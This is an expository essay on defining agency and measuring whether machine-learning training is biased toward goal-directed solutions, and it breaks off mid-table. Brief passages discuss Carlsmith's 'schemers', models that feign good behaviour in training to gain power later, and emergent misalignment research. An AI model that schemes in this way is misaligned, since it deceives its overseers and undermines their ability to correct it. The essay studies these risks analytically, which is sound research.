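# What Counts as an Agent When We Say a Learning Algorithm Is Biased Toward Agents

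## What must be specified before one can say that a learner prefers agents?

In machine learning, people obtain computer programs by fitting them to data or experience instead of writing them by hand. Some of these programs behave as though they had goals. For example, a chess program makes moves that lead to a win, so it is natural to say that it is trying to win. An agent here means a system that pursues a goal, and much writing on AI safety supposes that training tends to produce agents. In *Scheming AIs*, a long study of whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, Carlsmith (2023) assumes from the start that models are goal-directed. He remarks that most discussion of AI alignment (the attempt to give AI systems the aims their developers intend) makes the same assumption in some form.

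The claim that a learner prefers agents is about what training is likely to produce. It has no definite meaning until someone specifies which possible results count as agents and what "likely" is relative to.

Suppose a manufacturer trains the controller of a robot vacuum cleaner in one furnished flat. The controller is a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The training procedure runs the robot repeatedly and adjusts these numbers so that it picks up more dust. The procedure and the network together are the learner, and the trained controller is a solution. The solution gives the robot a policy, a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to each history of observations. For example, the policy might tell the robot to turn left after a certain series of camera images and a bump.

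Two solutions may both leave the flat spotless. One follows a fixed route that happens to cross every dusty spot, while the other steers toward dust wherever the camera shows it. Nothing in the training record distinguishes them, and they behave differently only once somebody moves the sofa. The learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it return one more often than the other. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia et al., 2018) gives the usual definition, that an inductive bias lets a learning algorithm prioritise one solution over another independently of the observed data. A closely related notion is the prior, the probability that the learner gives to each solution before taking the data into account. The prior mass of a set of solutions is the sum of their prior probabilities.

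Every learner has some inductive bias. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, derive this from the no-free-lunch theorem: if any function could have generated the data, no learning algorithm does better on average than another, so each is better only for some collection of functions, the ones it tends to learn. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) points out that "bias" in this sense means only that the learner selects from among the conclusions that the data alone permit. Since every learner is biased in this sense, the interesting claim is that a learner is biased toward agents, or "prefers agents" for short.

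### The claim as a ratio

Write S for the data and the task, and C(S) for the solutions that fit them. Let A be the agentic set, the solutions that some definition counts as agents. Let L be the learner's distribution over the solutions it returns, and let B be a baseline, a reference distribution over the same solutions. Then the claim is about the number

L(A | C(S)) / B(A | C(S)).

The numerator is the probability that the learner's solution is an agent, given that it fits. The denominator is the probability that a draw from the baseline is an agent, given that it fits. A ratio above one means a bias toward agents, and a ratio below one means a bias away from them. Anyone who claims such a bias has to specify all four ingredients: the agentic set, the learner's distribution, the baseline, and the data and task.

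The agentic set A is the part of the claim most often left vague, and this can make the claim empty. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that every input-output system can be explained in terms of goals; a rock, for example, may have the goal of rolling down a hill. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds a similar looseness in definitions based only on behaviour. Without qualification, these definitions count a system as directed toward anything it cannot influence, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from seeking an unreachable piece of cheese. If A contains everything, both probabilities and their ratio equal one for every learner and every baseline.

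A description of the learner's distribution has to state what varies from run to run (usually the random starting weights and the order of the data) and what stays fixed, including the training procedure. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, itself introduces inductive bias through the functions it can reach and the way it moves among them. On that view, the same network trained with two different optimisers counts as two learners, and a bias found in one may not appear in the other.

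The data and task must be specified because they can cause results that people attribute to the learner. Suppose the manufacturer rearranges the furniture before every training run, so that no fixed route succeeds and 98 per cent of the baseline's fitting solutions are dust-seekers. A learner that returns dust-seekers 99 per cent of the time then has a ratio of 1.01. It almost always produces agents but has almost no bias toward them, because the task had already excluded nearly everything else. Conversely, a learner that returns agents in 1 per cent of runs, against a baseline of 0.01 per cent, has a ratio of 100 but still hardly ever produces one. Somebody worried about what a training run will yield should look at the numerator, since the ratio measures how much the learner itself changes the proportion of agents relative to the baseline.

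### What the baseline does

The baseline is easy to overlook because people usually talk about bias without mentioning one. Suppose that exactly 1,000 settings of the vacuum cleaner's weights clean the flat perfectly, and that together they produce only ten different policies. Two of the ten policies are dust-seekers, and 800 of the 1,000 settings produce one of these two. The learner returns a dust-seeker in 40 per cent of runs.

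| Baseline | Share of agents under the baseline | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fitting policy equally likely | 20% | 2 | Bias toward agents |
| Each fitting weight setting equally likely | 80% | 0.5 | Bias away from agents |
| The manufacturer's previous training procedure | 40% | 1 | No bias |

The robots, the flat and the definition of an agent are the same in every row. Two people could examine the same training runs and agree on every measurement, yet report opposite biases.

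Which of the three baselines is correct depends on the question. Comparing with another learner suits a manufacturer who is deciding whether to switch methods. Comparing with random weight settings isolates what the training procedure adds to the network. Treating all policies alike measures the procedure and network together, though it is hard to see why a baseline that gives each gibberish policy as much weight as each sensible one should count as neutral. Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a town that has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob's tastes are unknown, should we spread our guesses evenly over restaurants or over cuisines? Carlsmith leans somewhat toward cuisines but does not consider the number of restaurants irrelevant.

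Experiments on small networks show how much this can matter. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between ten thousand and a million copies of a network from random starting weights. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error) or one of its variants, and normally stopped training each copy once it classified the training set perfectly. They then counted how often each "function", meaning a pattern of labels on a separate test set, appeared. They also estimated how often each function would appear among randomly drawn weights that fit the training set. These random-draw probabilities ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the frequencies among the trained networks closely matched them.

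If the same held for agents, the ratio against random weights would be near one for any agentic set, while the ratio against a uniform choice of functions could be extremely large or small. That is a big assumption, because the tasks were binary classifications of images, text and the like, with no policies among them. Mingard and colleagues also report smaller differences that shift with the optimiser and the batch size (the number of examples per update), and when probabilities span hundreds of orders of magnitude, a difference that looks small can easily be a factor of two. Carlsmith, who discusses this line of work, guesses that the order in which SGD builds up a model's properties affects the final result, as the order of steps plausibly does in evolution. If he is right, the ratio against random weights may be far from one.

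Each side of this comparison needs its own estimate. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives an algorithm for estimating the baseline, which is the probability that randomly drawn weights fall in a region defined by behaviour. It leaves to future work the task of estimating the measure of starting points from which training leads to that behaviour, which is close to the quantity needed for the learner's side.

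### Parameters, functions and programs

The table relied on the difference between counting weight settings and counting policies, but one can also count programs. A solution can be described as a setting of parameters, as the function from inputs to outputs that those parameters compute (for the robot, its policy), or as the program the network runs to get from input to output.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) uses the term "parameter-function map" for the mapping from a network's parameters to the function it computes. Many parameter settings give the same function. Swapping two neurons within a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output, so a layer of 40 distinct neurons has 40! equivalent orderings, about 8 × 10^47. In networks with the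 common ReLU neuron, which passes positive signals through and blocks negative ones, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the output unchanged. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) discusses both symmetries while working out how a distribution over parameters determines a distribution over functions.

Symmetries of this kind multiply the number of settings for most functions by similar amounts. Idle neurons multiply it by very different amounts, and *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) attributes the unevenness to them. Suppose a network has 10 inputs, one layer of 100 neurons and a single output, hence 1,100 weights, each of which can take 16 values including zero. A function that needs only two of the neurons fixes their 20 incoming and 2 outgoing weights, and sets the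 outgoing weights of the other 98 neurons to zero. This fixes 120 weights in total. The other 980 can take any value, because they feed neurons whose output is multiplied by zero. A function that needs 50 neurons fixes 600 weights and leaves 500 free. Counting in this way, the first function has 16^480 times as many settings as the second, or about 10^578.

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured how unevenly random weights map to functions in a network small enough to sample thoroughly, with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Such a network has 2^128 possible functions. The frequencies they observed fit a simple law under which the most common function takes about 1 per cent of all random draws. An even split would give each function roughly 3 parts in 10^39. The estimated probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude from the most common function to the rarest. The shape of the distribution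 over weights made little difference to this curve. This matters because, as Buzaglo and colleagues note, no uniform distribution exists over an infinite set, so anyone who wants a "flat" baseline over continuous weights has to pick a stand-in, such as a bell curve or a bounded range. In this example at least, the choice between counting weights and counting functions matters far more than the choice of stand-in.

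Programs are harder to count, because the number depends on how finely one describes them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add numbers modulo 59, the way a clock adds hours modulo 12. Some networks placed the two numbers as angles on a circle and added the angles, which requires multiplying inputs together. Others averaged the two points and worked out which slice of the circle the average fell in, which requires only absolute values. Both kinds of network learned the same sums, but only in the second kind did the numerical scores for the correct answer depend on the gap between the two inputs. Whether the networks compute the same function therefore depends on whether the output is taken to be the answer or the scores behind it. Researchers also disagree about whether these are two programs. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for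 Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, and differ only in low-level detail.

The three main definitions of an agent require different levels of description. Under the intentional-stance definition, a system is an agent if treating it as pursuing a goal explains or predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. This depends only on behaviour, so a description of the function is enough. Under the causal definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This also depends on inputs and outputs, but the description of the function must cover situations that training may never have produced. If the system adapts only through further training, the description must also include the learner.

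Under the mechanistic definition, a system is an agent if its internal computation searches or plans over options using a represented objective, so applying the definition requires knowing the program. One vacuum cleaner might plan its path at each step while another reads the same moves from a stored table. They have the same policy, but only the first is an agent under this definition. A baseline over functions doesn't define a probability for a set of programs that includes one but not the other. A setting of the weights determines both the function and the program, so each definition picks out a set of weight settings. It is therefore better to define the baseline over weight settings when comparing the three definitions, because otherwise they may disagree only because the baseline has changed.

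### Better scores, or a preference among equals

A learner may return agents because they score better in training, or it may return them even when other solutions score just as well. Carlsmith separates these possibilities with two ways of framing an argument about what SGD selects. He applies them to schemers, models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. In the "contributors to reward" frame, a property such as simplicity matters only through its effect on the score. For example, a schemer's goal might take fewer parameters to store, and the freed parameters could be used to earn more reward. In the "extra criteria" frame, simplicity counts in addition to the score. If a schemer and an honest model both score highly, SGD could select the schemer because its goal is simpler.

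Inductive bias in the strict sense belongs to the second frame, but whether the ratio captures it depends on how strictly one reads "fits the data". Suppose that agents make up 20 per cent of the baseline's draws among controllers that collect at least 90 per cent of the dust, and 60 per cent among those that collect at least 99 per cent. A learner that always reaches 99 per cent, and returns agents in 60 per cent of runs, has a ratio of three on the 90 per cent standard and one on the 99 per cent standard. The apparent preference on the looser standard arises entirely because agents clean better. Isolating an inductive bias therefore requires comparing solutions with nearly the same training score. The looser comparison is still worth making, as long as its result is not mistaken for a preference among solutions that perform equally well.

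The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger objected to Carlsmith that the two frames are equivalent. One can hold the inductive biases fixed and ask which model scores highest, or hold the score fixed and ask which model the inductive biases favour most, and with the right constants the answers coincide. This seems correct for a learner that minimises training error plus a penalty for complexity, because the solution it settles on has the lowest error at its level of complexity and the least complexity at its level of error. Such a learner may accept a slightly worse fit for a much simpler solution. Carlsmith replies with the example of a house-buyer who is known to hunt very hard for the lowest price and who also has some other criteria that nobody understands well. To predict which house the buyer chose, Carlsmith would look at the price. The reply doesn't refute the equivalence, but it makes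 a fair point about evidence. Researchers know that SGD selects for reward and know much less about what else it favours, so an argument that agents score better starts from a better-understood premise than an argument that SGD favours agents regardless of their score.

### Whether an inductive bias can reach as high as agency

A sceptic might accept the formula but doubt that "inductive bias" is the right name for what it measures. The textbook examples are low-level, such as a tendency toward smooth curves or the effect of weight decay, which keeps weights small. Keeping weights small has no obvious bearing on agency, which is a higher-level property. Safety researchers do use the term at that higher level. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists as an open problem which choices of optimiser or architecture most strongly tilt inductive bias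 toward helpful or deceptive behaviour. But listing the problem does not show that an answer exists.

A distribution over weight settings gives a probability to every set of them that one can define, however abstract the definition, so a learner's low-level tendencies already imply some ratio for agents, whether or not anyone can work it out. Researchers have also measured biases toward quite abstract properties. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict simulated planetary orbits, which it did accurately. They then fitted it repeatedly to small artificial datasets whose outputs depended only on the state that Newtonian mechanics assigns to the planets, and studied its predictions for inputs it had not seen. In the simplest version of their test, a learner with the right bias gives matching outputs to inputs that share a state and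 usually gives different outputs to inputs that do not. They compared the transformer with an oracle that was given the true state.

The transformer showed little bias toward Newtonian mechanics. When it was fine-tuned to predict forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the slice of data. So a bias toward a high-level property can be well defined and measurable, yet missing from a learner that performs excellently in training. Agency is a harder case because physicists agree on the Newtonian state, while there is no agreed oracle for whether something is an agent.

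Work on emergent misalignment comes closer to goals and motives. Training a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect that experts failed to predict in a pre-registered survey. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) treat the effect as a case study in inductive bias. Models can learn to misbehave on the narrow task alone, but Soligo and colleagues found the general solution more stable and more efficient. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find solutions with better broad behaviour at a similar or lower training loss, and found no strong examples. Holding the loss level is the right sort of comparison for an extra criterion. But the result bears only on the numerator, because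 failing to find alternatives shows where this learner tends to go, not how common the alternatives would be under a baseline.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) partly supports the sceptic. Its experiments reproduced the misalignment, which a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to erase almost immediately. Much of that sudden recovery depended on the length of the responses in the training data. When the experiments evened out the lengths and preserved the meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. An apparent trait of the model was thus in good part an effect of response length. A measured bias toward agents could mislead in the same way. If the ratio changes when response length changes, it describes one learner on one dataset and has no single value for machine learning in general.

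## Which solutions count if an agent is whatever a goal explains best?

The intentional-stance definition takes its name and central idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and researchers have since turned that idea into scores computed from behaviour. But to claim that a learner is biased toward agents, we need to define the set of solutions that count as agents, and a score alone doesn't do that.

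### Dennett's stance and real patterns

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move. Taking the physical stance means using the laws of physics to trace the machine's electrical states. Taking the design stance means following the program's instructions. Taking the intentional stance means assuming that the computer has certain information and wants to win, then predicting the most reasonable move. Dennett thought that only the intentional stance was practical against the best chess computers of the time, because even their designers could no longer follow the programs in detail.

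In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that a system really has beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it acts rationally on them reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour. One objection is that a lectern would qualify, because we could predict that it will stay put by assuming that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett replies that this prediction adds nothing, since we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. Attributing a goal to a system is therefore justified only if it predicts something that a simpler description does not.

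This makes agency sound relative to the observer's abilities, but Dennett holds that the facts about how well the stance works are "perfectly objective", even though we are free to choose whether to adopt it. He imagines Martians who can calculate the motion of every particle on Wall Street without needing to mention beliefs. He argues that they would still miss something real, because a stockbroker can order 500 shares with indefinitely many different finger movements and the market will respond to all of them in the same way.

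According to *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a verbatim list. Suppose an image has 900 dots, each black or white. A verbatim list takes 900 bits. If every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, a short rule describes the whole image. If one dot in ten breaks the rule, an efficient code for the exceptions takes about 420 bits, so the rule still saves nearly half. If half the dots break it, the exceptions take all 900 bits, so the rule saves nothing.

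Goals can compress behaviour much more than this. Dennett's example is a chess player built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule. One could predict its next move by updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations, or by working out White's best move.

Dennett accepts that two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour. For example, Brown and Jones might attribute different beliefs and desires to Ella, both predict her well, and disagree about some important cases, with no further fact to settle who is right. Their disagreement need not change which solutions belong to the agentic set, because both explain Ella by what she wants, and membership only requires that some goal explains the behaviour well. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, on which a system instantiates a pattern well if a short program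 can compute the interpretation. An observer who called a vacuum cleaner a dust-seeker would then have to count the length of the program needed to translate its physical states into talk of dust and rooms.

### The probability that a system is an agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They consider a system that receives an observation and returns an action at each step. A device description gives the probabilities of the next action directly from the history of observations and actions. An agent description gives a reward function, and the observer works out which actions would best serve it. The same system can have both kinds of description, so the observer compares how well each predicts its actions.

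Write x for the sequence of observations and y for the sequence of actions. For devices, Orseau and colleagues take a weighted average, or mixture, of the predictions of many devices d:

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d d(y | x), where the weights w_d sum to one.

For agents they use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. For each candidate reward function u, they solve the planning problem to find the best actions in every state. They assume that the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Since nobody knows how often the agent errs, they average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. This gives a policy π_u for each goal, and a mixture over goals:

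M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u π_u(y | x).

They then give the two mixtures equal prior weight, and Bayes' rule yields

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)).

Their experiments use a triangle that moves in four directions around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons, which are the candidate goals. A device responds only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Four moves and six kinds of cell give 24 contexts, so there are 4^24, or about 3 × 10^14, deterministic devices.

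Suppose the triangle takes 20 steps down a long straight corridor with one balloon at the far end and the others behind it. Each step is the only best action for reaching that balloon, so averaging over ε gives the path a probability of 1/21, and the weight of 1/4 on that goal reduces this to 1/84. Under the device mixture, the first action in a new context has probability 1/4. Once an action has occurred n times in that context, the probability that it occurs again is (n + 1)/(n + 4). Multiplying the 20 probabilities gives 1/1,771. The agent description gives the path a higher probability because the device mixture has to learn the response from scratch.

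The table gives the negative log likelihoods that Orseau and colleagues report. Each is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture assigns to the observed moves, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | near 0 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
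| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | near 1 |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | near 0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |
| Changes goal on the way, with a goal-switching model | 64.49 | 30.30 | near 1 |
| The same path, without the goal-switching model | 64.49 | 92.14 | near 0 |

For the magenta balloon, the posterior probability is

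e^−11.31 / (e^−11.31 + e^−18.16) = 1 / (1 + e^−6.85) ≈ 0.999.

The observed moves are about 940 times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. Since the two started with equal weight, the odds are about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent.

An agent need not be efficient. The triangle takes nearly twice as many steps as necessary to reach the blue balloon, but it still counts as an agent because the balloon is hard to reach and no simple reactive rule predicts the route as well as the goal of reaching it does. The wall-follower is more debatable. The rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" predicts its path very well, and although one could say it wants to avoid walls, that was not among the four allowed goals.

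The random walk shows that the posterior can favor a description that predicts worse than uniform guessing. Giving all four moves equal probability yields a log loss of 100 × ln 4, or 138.63, which is lower than either mixture's. Neither description captures a pattern in Dennett's sense, yet the triangle is a device with probability 0.92, because the calculation considers only devices and agents. A high probability of agency could likewise come from a poor goal explanation that beats an even worse device explanation. Anyone using this posterior to define a set should also require the winning description to beat uniform guessing.

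In the last two rows, the triangle makes the same moves, heading for one balloon and then turning toward another. The goal-switching model gives the agent a probability of 1/(t + 1) of changing goal at step t. The triangle is almost certainly an agent under this model, but the same formula makes it almost certainly a device if goal changes aren't allowed. Whether the agentic set includes systems that change goals therefore depends on how the observer models agents.

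Orseau and colleagues also propose a general version that covers every computable device and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. A device's program can include an interpreter that takes a goal and plans for it, so any agent can also be described as a device, and this description need be longer than the agent description by at most the length of the interpreter. This limits how strong the evidence for agency can get, however long the observation lasts. If the interpreter were 20 bits long, the odds in favour of an agent could never exceed about a million to one.

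### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare the goal explanation with random choice instead of with a mixture of devices. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better one can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing uniformly. For a policy π, a utility function U (a goal written as a number for each outcome) and k available actions at each step, it is

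MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/k) ) ].

s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the action, and E_π is the average over outcomes when π chooses the actions. Each π_β models an agent that pursues U with a level of competence set by β. It takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is roughly the utility the agent can expect after taking that action. The model acts at random when β = 0 and approaches optimal behaviour as β grows. MacDermott and colleagues choose these models because each is the most random policy that achieves a given expected utility, so it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond the goal.

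Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or its right, each equally likely. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The model assigns probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β) to going toward the cheese, which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while uniform guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

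A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could put a minus sign on the score in such cases. It seems better not to do so for the agentic set, since avoiding something is also a goal.

If the mouse can't affect whether it gets the cheese, its MEG score is zero whatever it does. Any threshold above zero excludes all such cases, so the objection about unreachable cheese in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* doesn't count against MEG.

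The choice of rival explanation matters more. Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, treat a thermostat as a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. Its posterior probability of being an agent should therefore be near a half. But the thermostat gets the maximum MEG if switching the heating correctly is always the single best action. MEG compares the goal with random guessing, a much weaker rival than a simple reactive rule, so it will tend to count as agents many systems that would be classed as devices by the posterior.

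The formula above requires the observer to know the goal. Otherwise, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions, or over all utility functions of some chosen variables, such as the mouse's location. The result depends heavily on which goals the class contains. In practice, they represent the utility function with a neural network and search for the best one. The search may miss it, so they obtain only a lower bound. They also need to run other policies in the environment, so a recording of the system's behaviour is not enough.

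They tested both versions on a small grid with a cliff along one edge. As they made the policy more random, both scores fell toward zero. They then enlarged the goal region from one square to four and measured the optimal policy each time. Its score for the true reward fell, because many policies do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence of pursuing that goal. The score for an unknown goal stayed high because the policy headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal containing only those squares explained its path better than the true reward did. The goal that best explains a solution can therefore differ from the one people used to train it.

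### Ability, willingness and behaviour across many tasks

Suppose the mouse always follows its nose, but its nose is right only 80 per cent of the time. If the observer's model records the position of the cheese and not what the mouse smells, MEG is again 0.19, although the mouse is doing all it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticise earlier measures, including MEG, for mixing ability with goal-directedness in this way. They define goal-directedness as

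(R − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random),

where R is the system's average reward, R_random is the reward from acting at random, and R_capable is the reward that the system would get by making full use of its abilities. The mouse earns 0.6 on average, random movement earns 0, and nothing with the same nose could earn more than 0.6. Its goal-directedness is therefore 1.

Everitt and colleagues applied this to eight language models in spring 2025. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate a height when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task.

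The drawback for defining an agentic set is that someone has to supply the goal. If that goal is collecting dust, a vacuum cleaner that skilfully stayed near its charger would score badly, though it might be an excellent agent with a different goal. Concern about AI systems with unintended goals is largely about such cases.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, come closer to judging a whole policy. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate 300 grids of different sizes and obstacle densities, ten times each, and compared its moves with the optimal ones. The model chose optimal moves less often when grids were larger or had denser obstacles. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that it was not relying on accidental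 features of the layout.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. "Reach the goal square" explains most of this behaviour, but a goal that also gave some value to keys might explain more. An observer who tested only grids without keys would never find this out. Arghal and colleagues conclude that researchers need to examine the model's internals as well as test its behaviour. A failure may come from a lack of ability, and a system with other goals may behave well because doing so serves those goals.

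### From a score to a set

Turning a score into an agentic set requires choosing a threshold, a distribution of situations, and a way to judge a whole policy from its trajectories.

Whether a system passes a threshold on the posterior depends partly on how long one watches it. Suppose the goal explanation gains an average of 0.1 in log likelihood over the device explanation at each step. The probability of an agent is 0.95 after 30 steps and 0.99995 after 100, although the system has not changed. MEG also grows with the number of decisions. A mouse that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 1.93 over ten separate choices, well above the 0.69 of a perfect mouse that makes only one. Dividing by the maximum possible score removes this effect and gives the imperfect mouse 0.28 whether it makes one choice or ten.

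Neither Orseau and colleagues nor MacDermott and colleagues provide a cut-off, so somebody still has to decide whether 0.28 is enough. One could avoid the decision by letting solutions belong to the set to a degree. To claim a bias, one would then compare the average normalised score under the learner with the average under the baseline. This seems reasonable for a quantity that varies continuously, but a few strong agents and many weak ones can produce the same average.

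The distribution of situations can matter even more than the threshold. A mouse that ignores the cheese and always goes right has a MEG of zero if the cheese is on the right half of the time. If the cheese is on the right 80 per cent of the time, its MEG is 0.19, the same as that of the mouse that follows the cheese imperfectly. If the cheese is always on the right, the mouse gets the maximum score. Likewise, the vacuum cleaner with a fixed route looks as directed toward dust as the one that steers by camera if it is judged only in the flat where it trained.

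The philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives a reason to prefer a broad distribution. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he argues that talk of goals is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He thinks this condition would exclude thermostats, because one simple mechanism explains their behavior in every case. A broad distribution can include episodes that only a goal unifies, as well as episodes in which a fixed route fails.

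Even with a fixed distribution of starting points, a policy partly determines which situations it encounters. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can receive arbitrarily different scores if they differ in their first move and then spend their time in different places. When other agents are present, the distribution also has to specify how they behave. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives the example of two mice competing for the same cheese, where the best move for each depends on what the other does.

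In the experiments of Orseau and colleagues, the experimenter could make the triangle follow any chosen sequence of moves, so the results classify paths rather than policies. A path that visits five of the 24 device contexts is compatible with 4^19, or about 270 billion, deterministic devices, which may behave very differently in the other contexts. A learned solution can be run from many starting points, but the observer then has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose two rooms each contain a red and a blue balloon, and the triangle goes straight to the red one in the first room and straight to the blue one in the second. It looks like an agent if the observer scores each path separately and averages the scores, but much less like one if a single goal has to explain both paths. Requiring a single goal is closer to what people usually mean by having a goal, and MEG already does this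 by applying one utility function to everything the policy does.

With these choices made, the agentic set consists of all policies whose normalised score over the chosen distribution is at least the threshold. The set also includes every weight setting that produces such a policy, so we can measure the set's share of a baseline distribution over weights. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, the mouse that always goes right is an agent if the cheese is always on the right, but not if it is there only 80 per cent of the time.

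### Why a purely reactive network can be a member

This procedure does not require the system to think ahead. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, combined a search through possible continuations with a policy network, which takes the current position and returns probabilities for the next move. The policy network plays at a high level even without the search. Orseau and colleagues use it as an example of a purely reactive system that strongly invites the intentional stance. A description of it as a device would mostly be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

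They make this argument informally and do not compute a posterior, but the advantage could be large. Suppose the goal of winning narrows 200 legal moves to ten equally likely ones, and the network always plays one of the ten. Explaining its moves by that goal then gives a higher log-likelihood than uniform guessing does, by ln 20, or about 3.0, per move and about 300 over a game in which the network makes 100 moves. A planner that made the same moves would get the same score.

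One could object that the goal looks like a short description only because it leaves out the work of finding good moves. Orseau and colleagues notice a version of this problem. If the observer penalises devices for computation time but doesn't penalise agent descriptions for planning, almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest penalising the length of the reward function more heavily to compensate. It is hard to say whether this would be enough for Go, which takes an enormous amount of planning. If only the length of a description counts, the policy network very probably belongs to the agentic set. The answer is much less clear if computation counts too, because the network's own weights are a rather efficient way to predict its moves.

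Dennett would not mind counting a reactive network as an agent, since he thinks it is a strength of the intentional stance that it is neutral about how a system works inside. He does think that versatile behaviour severely constrains what is inside. A thermostat's control mechanism would work just as well attached to a water tank or a train, whereas a system that responds appropriately to many kinds of change has to be organised around its particular environment. But that organisation need not include planning. The intentional-stance definition depends only on behaviour, so either the vacuum cleaner that plans and the one that reads the same moves from a table are both agents, or neither is.

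## How far does the answer depend on which goals are allowed?

Orseau and colleagues classed a wall-following triangle as a device, but they might have classed it as an agent if they had allowed more goals. If any goal is allowed, every policy is optimal for some goal.

Any policy that picks one action in each situation is the only optimal policy for some reward function. One such function gives a reward of 1 for the action the policy picks and 0 for any other. The policy then gets 1 at every step, which is the maximum. A policy that acts differently in some situation gets 0 on its first step from there and can't make up the difference later, so it is not optimal. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, whose behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, given a suitable utility function.

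If the reward is the same whatever happens, every policy is optimal. A definition based on goals therefore excludes nothing unless the observer restricts the set of allowed goals (the reward class) or gives some goals more weight than others.

One natural restriction is to allow only goals about outcomes in the world, not about the actions themselves. The observer then has to decide which outcomes exist. MacDermott and colleagues give no credit for goals that a system cannot affect, but that does not settle which outcomes exist. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives the example of a mouse that collects black holes. Whether that mouse is goal-directed depends on the observer's ontology, the things the observer takes to exist.

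### Two places and four verdicts

A small example shows how much restricting the allowed goals can matter. Suppose a robot is always at one of two places, A or B, and at each step it either stays or moves to the other. It has four possible policies, and all of them fit the training data equally well.

| Policy | At A | At B | Learner's probability | Baseline's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
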